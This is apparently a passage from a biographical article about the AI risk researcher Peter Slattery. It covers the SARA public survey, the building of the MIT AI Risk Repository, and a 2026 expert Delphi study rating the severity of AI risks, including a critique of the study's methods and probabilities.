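In a post of 1 December 2022, adapted from a talk he gave that July, Saeri argued that good AI governance depends on particular people doing particular things, so it helps to ask "WHO needs to do WHAT differently". His example was getting mid-sized AI companies to document how they develop their models, so that outside auditors could check the process. A behavioural scientist would first find out what stops the companies from doing this. Developers might never have used such records, might fear exposing customers' data, or might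 think that small firms already face too much regulation. The researcher would then choose a remedy that suits both the barrier and the organisation using it, and test it. For example, training does little for a team whose main problem is privacy law, and a non-profit cannot fine companies.

This example uses imaginary companies and research, so it demonstrates a method but does not show that the method works on AI developers. Slattery was among those who gave Saeri feedback on the article.

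Grundy considered the shortage of people from the individual's point of view in *Why people want to work on AI safety (but don't)*, which the *Ready Research* page on the EA Forum dates to 24 January 2023. When readers described what held them back, Grundy recommended the curriculum of the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals and discussing it with other people. The barriers these readers described are directly relevant to Slattery's claim that many potential contributors never get started.

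The Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA) became the group's most substantial AI project. Ready Research and the University of Queensland questioned 1,141 Australian adults online between 18 January and 5 February 2024. They set quotas for age, gender and state or territory, then adjusted the results using census data to better reflect the population. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund funded the project.

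The survey found that in early 2024 about four in ten Australians supported the development of AI and three in ten opposed it. Of 14 possible harms, people worried most about AI acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. They most often chose preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes as a priority for the government. Nine in ten wanted a national regulator for AI, and eight in ten agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About a third thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years.

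One reader was surprised that the public sounded so much like specialists in existential risk, and wondered whether the survey had led people to express more concern than they felt. A team member replied that the answers might have differed if the questions had described each policy's downsides. This omission matters most for the questions about regulation, since it is easy to support a regulator when nobody mentions a downside. "Moderately likely" is also too vague to convert into a probability.

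Saeri was the contact for SARA. Slattery has no documented role in it, and he was already working with MIT by the time of the fieldwork.

### Joining MIT FutureTech

Slattery ended his series by saying he would probably look for a fractional role. He also spent ten months at the University of Queensland helping to develop the course on doing good. This work probably overlapped with the same period, since Noetel published a draft plan for the course on 16 December 2022.

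Slattery first joined MIT FutureTech as an affiliate researcher for two months, probably starting in the second half of 2023. According to his LinkedIn profile, he then spent six months there as a visiting researcher, studying the risks from AI, how important they are and how organisations are responding. He seems to have stayed on the staff at Monash until about the middle of 2024, overlapping with his first months at FutureTech.

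An old staff page at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes Slattery as a visiting scientist who helped with research operations and studied what encourages or prevents the adoption of AI. This was close to what he had done in Australia. In October 2023 he asked EA Forum readers to recommend project management software for research labs. His EA Forum profile describes his work at FutureTech as "fractional movement building", which fits his advice to do such work from a conventional job at an institution people already trust.

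On 19 December 2023, Slattery posted a hiring notice, *Positions at MITFutureTech*, on the EA Forum. It advertised four postdoctoral positions under the group's director, Neil Thompson, at $70,000 a year, and mentioned openings for research scientists, research assistants and operations staff. The postdocs would study what AI might automate as models grow, what could slow its economic benefits, how automating one task affects the rest of a business process, and how much firms' productivity rises with better computing.

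All four projects were mainly economic, and applicants needed a PhD in economics or a related field. But MIT FutureTech opened its notice by telling forum readers that its work was highly relevant to understanding and reducing the risks of AI, and that it was among the ten largest recipients of Open Philanthropy's grants for global catastrophic risks and AI governance. It recommended the jobs to people who wanted to have an impact on AI governance through research, strategy, policy or communication.

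## Work at MIT FutureTech: the AI Risk Repository, the expert study and the team

Neil Thompson founded MIT FutureTech in 2019 and directs its research on how progress in computing and AI affects science and the economy. The group works across MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and the business school's Initiative on the Digital Economy, and Thompson is a principal research scientist at both. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Neil Thompson*, the group has attracted more than $25 million in funding. Thompson was previously an assistant professor of innovation and strategy at the business school. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Neil Thompson*, he has also advised businesses and government on the future of Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

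MIT IDE still listed Slattery as a visiting scientist in September 2024, and CSAIL listed him as a postdoctoral associate in December 2025. By June 2026 he was a research scientist, the title given in MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). His profile at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares and coordinates policy, lists him as a member of its Expert Group on AI Incidents. He also kept recruiting for FutureTech, posting four more hiring notices for operations, technical and design staff from his EA Forum account, PeterSlattery, in 2024.

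### Building the AI Risk Repository

In VentureBeat's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*, Slattery explained that the repository grew out of the team's attempt to learn how organisations were responding to AI risks. The team wanted a complete list of risks to use as a checklist, but didn't find one. The existing classifications were "like pieces of a jigsaw puzzle", each useful but incomplete. Anyone who needed a complete list had to review a scattered literature or rely on a few frameworks that might leave something out.

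The other reason was the confusion over terms that Slattery had complained about in 2023. "Privacy", for example, may mean that a model should not leak personal details from its training data, or that people should be free from government surveillance. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) offered the database as a "common frame of reference", the phrase Slattery had used for his doctoral work on persuasion.

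*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full. In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for documents that combined AI with a word such as "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk". It also followed references and citations and asked experts what was missing. This produced 17,288 records. Two people screened the titles and abstracts with ASReview, software that learns from each decision and puts the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped when new records no longer seemed relevant, which left 9,343 unread.

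Stopping early risked missing relevant papers, so the team checked whether the software would find four key papers it already knew about. The first version brought up three and ranked the fourth several thousand places down the queue. The screeners then switched to a different machine learning model, which put the missing paper among its first two suggestions. The unread records may still contain other relevant papers. After reading 91 documents in full, the team kept 43.

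The team copied every risk from each document into a spreadsheet with its description, source and page number, keeping the original wording as far as possible. Some frameworks described how a risk comes about, while others described the harm it does. No single scheme could cover both, so the team built two to sort the risks.

The team built each taxonomy by "best fit" framework synthesis, which means taking the most suitable published scheme, trying to sort the data with it, and changing it wherever something doesn't fit. For causes, the team started with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and revised it over three rounds. For harms, it started with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. Many risks about AI systems failing or pursuing their own goals didn't fit any of that taxonomy's six areas, so the team added a seventh.

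One of the paper's examples is a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. By the definitions in the two taxonomies, it belongs here:

| Question | Choices | Fake news for political gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who causes it? | Human, AI, other | Human |
| Is it intended? | Intentional, unintentional, other | Intentional |
| When does it happen? | Before deployment, after deployment, other | After deployment |
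| What kind of harm is it? | Seven domains with 24 subdomains | Malicious actors and misuse: disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale |

The domains overlap, and the coders chose the most relevant one for each risk. The example resembles misinformation, but the closest subdomain there covers AI systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently, such as a chatbot that invents a medical fact. The chatbot's error would count as caused by AI, unintentional and after deployment.

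The first public version, in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 frameworks. The team added 13 documents that December (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Updates*, 2024), and by the end of 2025 the database had 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The database counts entries, so the same risk can appear more than once. If two frameworks both list privacy leaks, it has at least two entries for them, and it counts a broad category as well as its subcategories. The growth therefore reflects how much people have written about AI risk and doesn't measure how much riskier AI has become.

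Slattery's jigsaw comparison fits the data well. The average framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the widest covered 20. Some shortfall was inevitable because the subdomains come from pooling all the frameworks, but covering a third is low for documents meant to classify AI risks in general.

Two subdomains were especially rare. Only 3% of frameworks included the welfare and rights of AI systems, and 7% included risks from several AI systems interacting. Slattery and colleagues suggest that future frameworks cover both more fully. But they had excluded documents about a single type of risk, such as a paper devoted entirely to AI welfare, so the low figures show that general frameworks rarely cover these subjects, but not whether researchers neglect them.

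The paper lists several weaknesses. One person coded each risk, consulting the team where needed. The search left out documents that weren't in English and those about a single industry, such as medicine. The causal categories are also simplifications, because many risks arise from people and AI systems together, and developers often keep retraining a model after they release it.

The team has not yet tested whether outsiders would put a new risk in the same category as it did. This is probably the most important gap in a project meant to supply a shared language, because the categories don't help two auditors who classify the same risk differently.

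The database also doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they say their mapping reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, where risks are well understood and manageable. The mapping can't identify such areas without information about how large the risks are or how well anyone controls them.

The 2026 version appeared in *Patterns*, a Cell Press journal, about 19 months after the first. That May, a forum reader discussing a different FutureTech preprint doubted that the group had ever published a peer-reviewed paper. Slattery replied that it had published many, including in *Science*, and that the preprint would almost certainly go to peer review but might take one or two years to come out.

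### Asking 272 experts which risks matter most

When the repository was first released, Thompson told VentureBeat that the next phase should show which risks most concerned experts. This led to a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers between rounds. They can learn from each other's reasons, and the anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group.

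*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 272 experts in 37 countries. The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The experts considered the repository's 24 subdomains but rated severity only for those they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

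For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming that they would make sensible, cost-effective efforts ("pragmatic mitigations").

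Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These are the averages for five of them:

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
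| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The first two rows overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or hacking, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own aims or an accident.

With mitigations, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. The largest drops were among the risks that started highest. The experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, but higher estimates also have more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate the two explanations. They deliberately kept the description of the mitigations brief, so the experts may have pictured quite different policies.

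The top five risks by severity, which include false information, scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but twentieth by severity.

The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. AI users and people affected by AI decisions had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. People affected by AI decisions had median responsibility ratings of only 2 or 3 for most risks. Developers of general-purpose AI models were rated 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly all risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies were rated similarly. The experts considered these developers moderately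 vulnerable, but mainly to lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage. They thought the information, finance and national security sectors were the most exposed.

A gap like this is normal. Airline passengers, for example, are more vulnerable to a crash than the engineers responsible for preventing one. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation closes the gap with mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability, and that comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing. They argue that everyone benefits when a developer slows down for safety, but only that developer bears the burden.

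This argument is persuasive, but it is the team's own. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, says the experts "point to" the need for enforceable rules and international coordination. Some did call for regulation in their comments, but the survey had no question about which measures would work. It also used a single rating for responsibility, which combined being able to address a risk, having a duty to address it, and helping to cause it, so a high score for governments could mean any of these.

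### What the probabilities can show

The team invited 826 people who were either in its own database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals or suggested by participants, and 163 of them took part. The other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Every participant needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions.

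These criteria, like the ones Slattery suggested to Yonatan Cale in 2023, establish experience rather than good judgement. People who already worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. Most participants (79%) came from Europe or North America.

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge most forecasters lack. But the specialists have no track record of accurate predictions, and in earlier research, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters did. The team says its results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which is not very reassuring because that is the difference between 2% and 20%. Forecasting tournaments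 have given figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those are for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, so they don't refute the study.

The definition of "catastrophic" probably affects the results more than anything else. A loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, counts as catastrophic, and so do a million deaths. An expert could think such a loss quite likely without expecting that many deaths, so an 18% chance of catastrophe from power centralisation is not an 18% chance of mass death. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it during testing because some risks already cost more than that every year. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different harms in mind.

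It is also tempting to combine the numbers. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or 85%. But the risks aren't independent. One AI-enabled attack with a biological weapon could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics all at once. As MIT Sloan reported, the researchers warned against adding the figures up, and the study did not ask for an overall probability.

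After Slattery (2026) announced the results on the EA Forum in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that already existed. The study doesn't provide the data to tell, because both scenarios include AI and the experts didn't estimate how much cybercrime or inequality they would expect without it.

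Thompson called the results "incredibly worrisome" and said that risks of this size would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. The comparison is fair as a standard for what society should accept, but those industries can base their estimates on accident records and engineering tests, whereas Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of "expert belief". Slattery told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen." The study is good evidence that many specialists see serious danger in many different areas, but weak evidence for any particular percentage.

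### Who did what

Sources differ on who leads the repository. In March 2026 the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Team* page listed Saeri as project director and Slattery as engagement lead. Slattery's MIT IDE profile, which includes his publications up to June 2026, describes him as leading the AI Risk Repository project. Both may be right, because the repository is now part of a larger MIT AI Risk Initiative, which Saeri directs and which also tracks AI incidents and maps laws and standards.

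Four of the repository paper's ten authors, Slattery, Saeri, Noetel and Grundy, had worked together at Ready Research. Slattery, the first author, helped to conceive the project, design the method, collect and analyse the data, and write the first draft. Saeri did the same, and managed the project with Noetel and Thompson. Grundy and Jess Graham, a research coordinator at the University of Queensland, worked on the method, data and analysis. Grundy has since left the team.

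The other four authors supervised and commented on drafts. They were Risto Uuk of KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies; James Dao and Soroush Pour of Harmony Intelligence, a company that tests AI systems for risks; and Stephen Casper, a researcher at CSAIL. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the work.

Slattery had a smaller part in the expert study. He helped conceive and design it, took part in the research and edited the paper, but Noetel wrote the first draft and did the analysis with Graham. Saeri ran the project with Graham and Noetel. Thompson supervised it and obtained funding from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the design but had no influence on the analysis. The severity scale drew on earlier work by Simon Mylius, a project leader on the MIT team. The paper has 188 authors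 because many of the experts who answered the survey are co-authors.

### Slattery's public views on AI risk

As engagement lead, Slattery often explains the team's work to outsiders. He told Burnham that the purpose of the expert study was to work out "who needs to do what differently", almost the same words Saeri had used about AI governance in 2022.

He thinks AI is especially suited to cyberattacks because coding and hacking are among its fastest-improving abilities and most modern infrastructure runs on software. People who could not hack before may now be able to do some hacking, and those who could may work faster. He similarly says that deepfakes, surveillance and chemical or biological weapons were all possible before AI, but that AI makes them much easier. This partly answers Grilo, since AI can make an old danger worse, but it gives no estimate of how much worse.

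Slattery calls competition between companies and countries an "instrumental risk that creates other risks", because those who expect a large advantage from AI have reason to hurry and spend too little on safety. He told MIT Sloan that the people best placed to reduce the risks are not the ones most likely to suffer from them, and that laws, treaties and other collective action may therefore become necessary.

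His advice to business leaders is more cautious. He tells them to keep what already works and to examine, one business process at a time, where AI could benefit them and where it could disrupt what they sell. He says this response has to be "continuous and constant from now on". He thinks they can start without waiting for perfect forecasts or regulations, by discussing AI wherever they already discuss cybersecurity and privacy.

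He is now working on the AI Risk Index, which addresses the same question that led to the repository. The team plans to compare what experts recommend with what more than 200 AI developers, other companies and governance bodies are doing. The team will rely on public documents, so it may find it easier to show what organisations say about their risks than what they do about them.
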